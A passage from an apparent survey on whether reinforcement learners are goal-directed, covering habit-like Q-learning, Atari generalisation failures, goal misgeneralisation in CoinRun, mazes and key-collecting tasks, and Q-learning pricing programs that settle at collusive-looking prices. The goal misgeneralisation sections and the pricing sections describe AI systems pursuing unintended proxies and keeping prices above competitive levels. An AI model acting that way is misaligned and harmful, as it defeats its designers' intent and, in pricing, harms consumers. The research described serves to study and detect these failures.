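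The delay grows with the length of the game. In the counter game, the program makes only two moves, so an unrewarded win starts to lower the entry for the opening move in the second game. If the program made 20 moves per game and always passed through the same positions, that entry would not start to fall until the twentieth game. A smaller step size would make it fall more slowly. Such a learner could never adjust in time for a choice it faces only once.

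Both sides have a point, but one describes the learning process and the other describes single moves. Over hundreds of games, the learner's behaviour depends on the reward for winning, so it seems fair to say that the learning process pursues reward. A single move does not respond to the current reward. When the program takes one counter from four in the first game without a reward for winning, it does so because earlier wins were rewarded, and it would make the same move if a win now brought a reward of −100.

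### Shimi's question

If the psychologists are right, "goal-directed" might just mean "model-based". AI safety researcher Adam Shimi raised this possibility in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* after reading about habits in Sutton and Barto's textbook. The passage reminded him of an example by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, about two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out its moves from the rules, and the other looks them up in a giant table. The first seems more goal-directed, even though both make the same moves. Shimi noted that the table is comparable to model-free learning only if it was learned from experience, since a programmer could also have written it by hand.

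Shah replied that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, because they search for a course of action that brings high reward. He thought that powerful model-free systems usually are too, and mentioned OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play complex video games, and AlphaZero with its search turned off. He regards goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Even a program that gets through mazes by always following the right-hand wall seemed somewhat goal-directed to him, although it has no model of the maze. Another commenter agreed that using a model suggests agency but denied that every capable agent must be model-based. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, something is an agent to the extent that a description in terms of goals fits it.

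Shah and the psychologists are looking for different kinds of flexibility, as the wall-follower shows. Shah calls a system goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve its goal. The wall-follower does fairly well by this standard, since it reaches the exit of many mazes it has never encountered. But it would fail a devaluation test, because it would walk to the exit just as reliably if there were a fire outside. A planner can fail in the same way. If its programmer fixed the reward for a win at 1 and gave it no way to change that number, it would find good moves under any new rules it knew about, but it would still play to win long after winning no longer brought any benefit.

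## Whether game-playing networks follow winning or its usual signs

The devaluation test changes the reward for winning, but an experimenter can also keep the reward the same and change the game. Particular colours, positions and movements on the screen can coincide with winning throughout training, like the red exits in Mikulik's mazes. An experimenter can tell whether the policy follows winning or one of these signs only by testing it in a game where the signs no longer coincide with winning.

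Adding a lamp to the counter game shows how a Q-learner can come to follow a sign. Suppose the lamp lights whenever two counters are left on the program's turn, and at no other time. Instead of using a table, the program calculates each action's Q-value by adding a weight for the size of the pile to a weight for the lamp, which counts double because the lamp is bright. With two counters left, the correct value of "take two" is 1, so the weights for that action settle when

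weight for a pile of two + 2 × weight for the lamp = 1

Both weights start at 0. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the lamp's weight always changes twice as much as the pile's. The weights end up at 0.4 for the lamp and 0.2 for the pile, which means the lamp supplies 0.8 of the value.

The Q-values are now correct for every position that occurs in training, and the program always wins from four counters. But if someone lights the lamp while four counters are left, the value of taking two rises from 0.5 to 1.3. Taking one still has a value of 1, so the program takes two and may lose. With the lamp lit at three counters, it takes two and certainly loses. If the lamp had sometimes lit at random during training, the prediction errors would have pushed the lamp's weight back towards 0.

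### Small changes to Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested DQN, with three later improvements, on the Atari game Amidar. The player walks along a grid of lines, earns points the first time it covers each segment, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers wrote an editable copy of the game so they could start the trained networks in positions that could not have come up in training. To create these positions, the researchers removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment, filled in up to four segments, or started the player somewhere new.

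Filling in a segment leaves the player less to do, yet in one example it cut the reward to about a tenth. Given a new starting position or filled segments, the network mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. Networks trained on these altered versions reached 90% and 77% of the normal score, so both versions were still playable. The results for removing enemies are harder to interpret, because even networks trained without them reached only 14%.

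The network also overestimated its future reward in the unfamiliar positions, as the counter player does when the lamp lights at the wrong time. In the ordinary game its errors were small and centred on zero. Networks that had begun every training game with 50 random moves, and so had more varied experience, earned almost twice as much in the altered positions. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation, arguing that a policy trained on more of the states it can reach is less likely to exploit correlations that hold only in training.

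### Other modes of the same game

Witty and colleagues chose their own alterations, but many Atari games already had alternative modes, written decades earlier for human players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default modes of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other modes without further training. The results were clearest in Freeway, where a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. Each DQN score in the table is an average over five training runs.

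| Freeway mode | DQN trained on the default mode | DQN trained on this mode | Repeating the best single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Faster, heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| The same, with a full setback after a collision | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

In heavier traffic, the network trained on the default mode scored far less than a program that repeated one action, presumably moving up, so it had not learned a general rule of going up and avoiding cars. As it trained on the default mode, its scores in heavier traffic first rose and then fell, which suggests that it was fitting more and more closely to one pattern of traffic. Two standard ways of discouraging this, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalising large weights, raised the scores in heavier traffic to 5.8 and 4.4. They helped less in most of the other games.

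### Following the opponent's paddle

A low score shows that a policy depended on something that changed, but it doesn't show what that was. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues identified the sign that a Pong program followed in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They trained programs with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and converted some into decision trees that a person can read. The tree for Pong moved its paddle according to the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

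When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, the trees and ordinary PPO networks did no better than random play, and DQN's scores fell similarly. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced each network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not indicate that this would happen. A tree trained without the opponent among its inputs could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

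Hiding a paddle creates a screen unlike any in training, which might confuse a network even if it normally tracked the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the program. DQN went from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15. Three later variants of Q-learning also went from winning to losing, as did PPO, which had won by 18 and now lost by 15. IMPALA, a policy-gradient system with a different network, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9.

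The same researchers altered 17 games, mostly in ways that should make them easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. In Breakout, turning all the bricks red made no clear difference to its score, but turning the paddle and ball red cut it from 123 to 4. More than 120 people also each practised one game and then played its altered version, and their average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. However, the people could keep learning while they played the altered version, whereas the networks were frozen.

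Some of the drops in score are also weak evidence about whether a network is trying to win. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys brings more reward. DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19 when the researchers removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. A program that had learned to score by punching monkeys would lose most of its points in this version, even if it understood the game perfectly.

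### Running past the coin

In most of these experiments the programs simply played badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied programs that kept their skills in a changed game but used them to reach the wrong result. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can occur even when the designer has chosen the right reward.

Their main example is CoinRun, the game that Ward and colleagues used to test their definition of intention. The researchers trained a program with PPO on 100,000 levels. The only reward was for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still got past obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, sometimes touching it on the way. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a program trained this way got the coin in 59.13%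 of levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a baseline that ignored it.

In another experiment, the program learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, it still went to the corner. In a third, the program needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward, but it learned to pursue keys even when they didn't help it earn more. Keys were scarce during training. When they were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

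*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that also received its past rewards as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could copy an expert that knew the order. When it was paired with a partner that always chose a wrong order, it kept following the partner even as its reward became more and more negative. So a network that receives its rewards as an input will not necessarily respond to them the way Gwern's two-lever network would.

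Varying the training levels makes the problem less common. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the program's behaviour when the coin was moved. A program that always ran to the end would still touch the coin by accident in about half of those levels, losing only about 1% of the available reward, so the improvement is larger than the reward at stake might suggest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that favour training levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible result. These methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not eliminate it.

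### What carries over to Q-learning

The training levels would be just as ambiguous for a Q-learner, because the ambiguity comes from the rewards, not the learning rule. The lamp example shows that Q-values can be correct throughout training and still depend on the wrong feature.

CoinRun also provides some direct evidence about learned values. The PPO program has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the return from the current state. Like a Q-learner, the critic learns to predict reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A critic estimates the return from what the actor will do rather than from the best action, but a Q-network could make the same mistake.

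The program's behaviour at the end is less likely to carry over to a Q-learner. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall. A Q-learner has no separate actor, so if its Q-values followed the same pattern as the critic's estimates, it would tend to stay at the wall.

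The CoinRun experiments also don't show which sign a Q-learner would learn to follow, or how often. Shah and colleagues got the same result with V-MPO, so the effect isn't limited to PPO, but both methods train a policy directly, unlike Q-learning. The best evidence that Q-learning is similarly vulnerable comes from Pong, where DQN and PPO failed to almost the same extent against the opponent that stood still.

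### Three explanations of a failure

When the counter player takes two from four because the lamp is lit, a spectator could explain the mistake in three ways, each predicting different results in further tests.

- **Another outcome:** the program competently pursues something other than winning. It should then reach that outcome from new positions and around new obstacles.
- **Misperception:** the program pursues winning but mistakes the state, for example by taking the lamp to mean that two counters are left. Its moves should then suit the state it mistakenly represents, and correcting that representation should restore good play.
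- **Local responses:** the program has only learned links between features and moves. Correct information about the state should then help only if it happens to trigger the right move, and new obstacles should leave the program without any consistent result.

A strange goal and a strange belief can often explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not separate the first two explanations. Looking inside the counter player gives only limited evidence. The player has a weight for the lamp but no representation of "two counters left" that the lamp could wrongly activate, so local responses seem the best description.

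The mazes are the best evidence that a program can competently pursue another outcome, because each maze was different and the program had to find a new route to the corner. CoinRun is less convincing, because a program that runs right and jumps over obstacles might behave similarly without representing any destination.

Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau's test for agents and devices to try to distinguish competent pursuit from a breakdown in skill. They applied it to artificial paths in a grid, not to their trained networks. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. It can therefore distinguish pursuit of another outcome from this kind of local response. It would not detect misperception, because a program that mistook the goal's location would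 also head efficiently for the wrong place.

Evidence on misperception comes from Shah and colleagues, who found that their program scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a PPO program's internal state and concluded that it seemed not to represent the coin. So the program isn't detecting the coin and then rejecting it. It might still be looking for a coin that it assumes is at the end, but that would have given it some reason to stop at the passable wall, where it never stopped.

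The failures after colour changes in Breakout look more like a problem of perception, because the rules stayed the same. Blüml and colleagues compared ordinary PPO networks with programs that received information about objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based programs, but most gameplay changes still did. The decision tree in Delfosse's experiment also had the ball's position among its inputs and followed the paddle anyway. Better information about the screen is evidently not enough to prevent such failures, at least for programs trained with PPO.

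Of the Q-network experiments, only Witty's gives direct evidence on whether to favour misperception or local responses. The researchers compared activity in the network's last layer across positions. Where the network played worst, this activity was furthest from any seen in training, so the network wasn't simply mistaking new positions for familiar ones. The network also stood still instead of reaching some other result. Local responses fit these findings best, though a network could misperceive a position without confusing it with one it knew.

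An experimenter could record DQN's Q-values in Pong when the opponent's paddle stands still and the ball is about to pass DQN's own. If the Q-values stayed high until the point was lost, the network would be treating the opponent's paddle as a sign that the game was going well. If they fell beforehand, the network would be detecting the danger but lacking a suitable response. The Pong studies reported scores and maps of influential parts of the screen, which can't distinguish these two cases.

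Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the program is also capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would make it do the task well. Farebrother's study comes close to testing this for DQN. In Freeway's heavier traffic, a network trained with the two measures against overfitting went from 5.8 crossings to 20.2 after 10 million more frames, while a new network still made almost none after the same amount of training. But such a capability may amount to very little. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that networks trained without those measures had a head start in this mode mainly because they already tended to go up.

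### Game-playing systems since DQN

Learning programs now play Atari games better than DQN did. Blüml and colleagues note that by 2020 such programs had exceeded human performance on all the standard games. Their robustness has improved less. *JAXtari* (2026), which provides fast, editable versions of Atari-style games, still describes failure after small changes as a central challenge. A program that has a model of the game may also model it poorly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports a gap between how well five model-based programs play Pong and how well new policies play after learning only inside those programs' frozen models.

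General-purpose AI models can now attempt games without training on each one. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of 100 generated minigames when the game paused for the model to choose each move, but only 9% in real time. The survey also covers *AtariBench* (2026), which uses 20 Atari games to test models that take in images and text. Specialised PPO programs still came first in 14 of the 16 games where the comparison was possible.

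Researchers can also test what these models follow by giving them instructions. In an earlier version of AtariBench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played more cautiously when its prompt made avoiding hits the top priority, and its average reward rose from 177.9 to 195.4. DQN has no input for instructions, so researchers can't prompt it to track the ball instead of the opponent's paddle.

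## Whether pricing programs built on Q-learning try to collude

Two DQNs playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play when their rewards favoured cooperation, but economists have found that Q-learners can appear to cooperate without such rewards. In simulated markets, each program sets one seller's price and is rewarded only with that seller's profit, yet prices usually settle well above the competitive level. Sellers who agree to keep prices high generally break the law, so it matters whether the programs are trying to collude.

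### A market with two learners

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set a price in every period. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

and makes a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A seller loses customers when it raises its own price and gains them when its rival does.

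At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, their combined profit is highest. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplify the market by allowing only these two prices, which gives the first seller the following profits:

| First seller's price | Profit if the rival charges 1.93 | Profit if the rival charges 1.47 |
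|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Whatever the rival does, the low price earns more in that period. But if both sellers choose it, each earns 0.223 instead of 0.338.

In the full experiment, the programs choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The main version uses a step size of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. The probability of a random price after t periods is e^(−0.000004t), which is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. At this rate, each entry gets about 20 random tries.

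The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because each program's rival is also learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore ended a run once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs reached that point. They then measured the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

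### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, under which high prices count as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives firms an incentive to keep them high. To look for such a scheme, they let a pair of trained programs settle, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies again.

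When one program was forced to cut its price, the other usually cut its own in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other program's price fell to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost more from the low prices that followed than it had gained from the cut.

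The two-price market shows how a response like this could keep prices high. Suppose both programs charge the high price after any period in which their prices matched, and the low price after any period in which they differed. Game theorists call this rule win-stay lose-shift. A program that cuts its price earns 0.368, then 0.223 while both prices are low, and then the high prices return. With a discount factor of 0.95, the program earns about 0.58 over those two periods, less than the 0.66 it would have earned by keeping its price high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that the rule also has the advantage of recovering from mistakes. Under the "grim trigger" rule, by contrast, a single cut leads to low prices forever.

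Calvano and colleagues also varied what the programs could remember and how much weight they gave to future profits. Programs without memory, which can't respond to a rival's price cut, priced almost competitively. At a discount factor of 0.35, which gives little weight to a rival's later response, the profit gain fell to 16%. This is good evidence that later consequences help produce the high prices.

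Calvano and colleagues also point out that after a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering. They think this would be hard to explain if prices were just returning mechanically to a resting point. This argument is weaker, because a lookup table can assign any price to any state, and so there is no reason to expect a mechanical return to be smooth.

### High prices without punishment

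In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Q-learners reach high prices even though punishment is impossible because the programs have no memory and a discount factor of 0. Their products are identical and cost 2 to make, and customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 10. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sale. All table entries start between 10 and 20, higher than any possible profit, so a program tries one price after another as each earns less than its entry.

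The median price settled at 8.34, although the competitive price is just above 2. Asker and colleagues then changed the update so that, in each period, the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all the entries. Every run then settled at 2.13, after about 105 periods.

The first kind of program can get stuck as follows. Suppose both sellers have settled at 8.3 and earn 3.15 each. Either could earn 6.2 by charging 8.2 and taking the whole market. But perhaps whenever a program charged 8.2 in the past, it sold nothing because its rival charged less. With a step size of 0.1, 15 such failures lower the entry for 8.2 from 15 to 3.09, which is less than the 3.15 earned at 8.3. The program then keeps charging 8.3 and never tries 8.2 again, so the entry is never corrected even though 8.2 is now the better price. The greedy counter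 player got stuck in the same way when it never tried taking one from four.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) reached a similar conclusion about independent learners that trade a storable good and whose only instruction is to maximise profit. Applying their model to battery operations, they found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than from sophisticated algorithms.

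In a reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish "genuine" collusion, which depends on punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which programs miss a chance to earn more. They tested programs in a market like Asker's, but with a cost of 1. Without memory, programs that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while programs that started with very high entries settled much higher. Programs with memory that explored at random set competitive prices at low discount factors and earned over 80% of monopoly profits at high ones.

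So Asker's first result depends partly on how the programs explore, and doesn't by itself explain the high prices in the 2020 experiment. But Asker and colleagues also studied programs that remember past prices and value future profits. Updating every entry led to much lower prices for these programs too, though still above the competitive level. The form of the update therefore affects prices even when punishment is possible.

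Den Boer and colleagues object to the price-cut test itself. Suppose that, in their two-price market, both programs charge the low price only after a period in which the first program alone charged it. If an experimenter forces the first program to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, just as they would under win-stay lose-shift. Yet the second program could charge the low price forever without the first responding, and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. The experimenter would discover this profitable price cut only by forcing the second program to make it.

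In 1,000 runs of Q-learning in this market, both programs ended up with win-stay lose-shift 41% of the time and with grim trigger 2.4% of the time. In more than half the runs, at least one program could have done better against the other's final policy with a different policy of its own. Even so, both programs charged the high price about three quarters of the time.

### Tests on frozen pairs

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 15-price market, then stopped their learning. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its price in 99% of pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92%, much as in the original experiment. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also lowered its price in 94% of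 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, before prices returned to their earlier levels.

A response looks less like retaliation if it is the same for a price rise as for a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had called an earlier finding of this kind puzzling, but pointed out that it is compatible with genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes price rises. The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. In 89% of the frozen pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually leads to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

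Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to play against each frozen program. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy usually loses money, but the best plan, which can involve a series of price changes, raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. This conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' claim that trained programs leave very little scope for exploitation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation considered only one-step changes. Training also seems to matter. When they trained pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4%, though they tested only five such pairs.

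High prices also depended on which programs were paired together. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when programs with learning switched off were paired with partners from other runs. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar fall when they rematched programs that were still learning, though the profit gain partly recovered as the new pairs adapted.

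These results are strong evidence against the idea that each program has a general strategy for deterring rivals. They don't explain why prices in the original experiment depended so much on the discount factor. One possible explanation is that price cuts during training often led to lower profits later, which reduced the Q-values of those cuts, even though the resulting policies would not deter a rival that planned ahead.

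Other recent work is divided. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts the punishment interpretation and proposes to prevent collusion by removing the punishments. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, there may be little punishment to remove. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain conditions Q-learners stay at high prices once experimentation ends, and gives a minimum probability of this happening. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), pricing systems much simpler than Q-learning can also reach high prices, without any punishment or learned threats.

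### Joint profit, own profit or neither

Even if the programs do punish price cuts, each may be pursuing only its own profit, with the high joint price as a means to it. Under win-stay lose-shift, a program that has just undercut its rival charges the low price again in the next period. If the rival keeps its price high, it earns 0.118 and faces the same choice a period later. If it lowers its price, it earns 0.223 and high prices then return. The rival's own profit is therefore enough to explain the "punishment", even if deterrence plays no part.

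There is also direct evidence that the programs don't maximise joint profit. When one seller has lower costs, joint profit is highest if that seller expands and the other contracts. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs instead divided the gains in favour of the less efficient seller. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their programs with a rival that charged a high price until it was undercut, then switched permanently to a low price. In 77% of cases, the program undercut the rival within four periods.

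Own profit is a more plausible goal than a joint high price, at least for the learner, since it is the only reward in the update. It fits the frozen policies less well, because most of them miss more profitable ways of playing against the partner they trained with. If high prices come from incomplete exploration, a frozen program repeats a price because the values in its table are too low for the alternatives. By Butlin's standard, it may be trying to make a profit and doing it badly. Someone who thinks that trying requires predicting the result would say that it pursues neither its own profit nor a joint high price.

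Den Boer and colleagues add that the high prices arrive too late to matter to a firm that discounts future profits at the same rate as the program. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 periods account for at least 99.9% of the return measured from the start of training, and in those periods the programs choose almost entirely at random. This is a good reason to doubt that a firm would adopt the program to earn collusive profits. It is weaker evidence about what a trained program pursues, since its Q-values estimate the return from the current period onwards.

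### Why the law finds the case hard

Competition law usually targets agreements between firms, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines explicit collusion in terms of such agreements. Calvano and colleagues point out that their programs leave no trace of an agreement. The programs don't communicate, and nobody designed them to collude. A case based on intent isn't much easier to make, because a seller can install a program to raise its own profit without intending to coordinate, and there is only weak evidence that the program itself intends to.

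The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports no consensus on whether existing US antitrust law can deal with collusion that algorithms learn on their own. Asker and colleagues quote Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who said in 2018 that "the challenges that automated systems create are very real" and warned of the harm if such systems helped companies to fix prices. Private lawsuits have made a more familiar claim, that the developer of a pricing algorithm and the firms that adopted it had an unlawful agreement (Harrington 2024, *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*), so the court can look for an agreement among people.

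It is also unclear how often the problem arises in real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspect program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. If an authority only forced a price cut, it would see apparent retaliation in almost every pair of programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained. It would also have to force a price rise to discover that the programs respond in much the same way to both.
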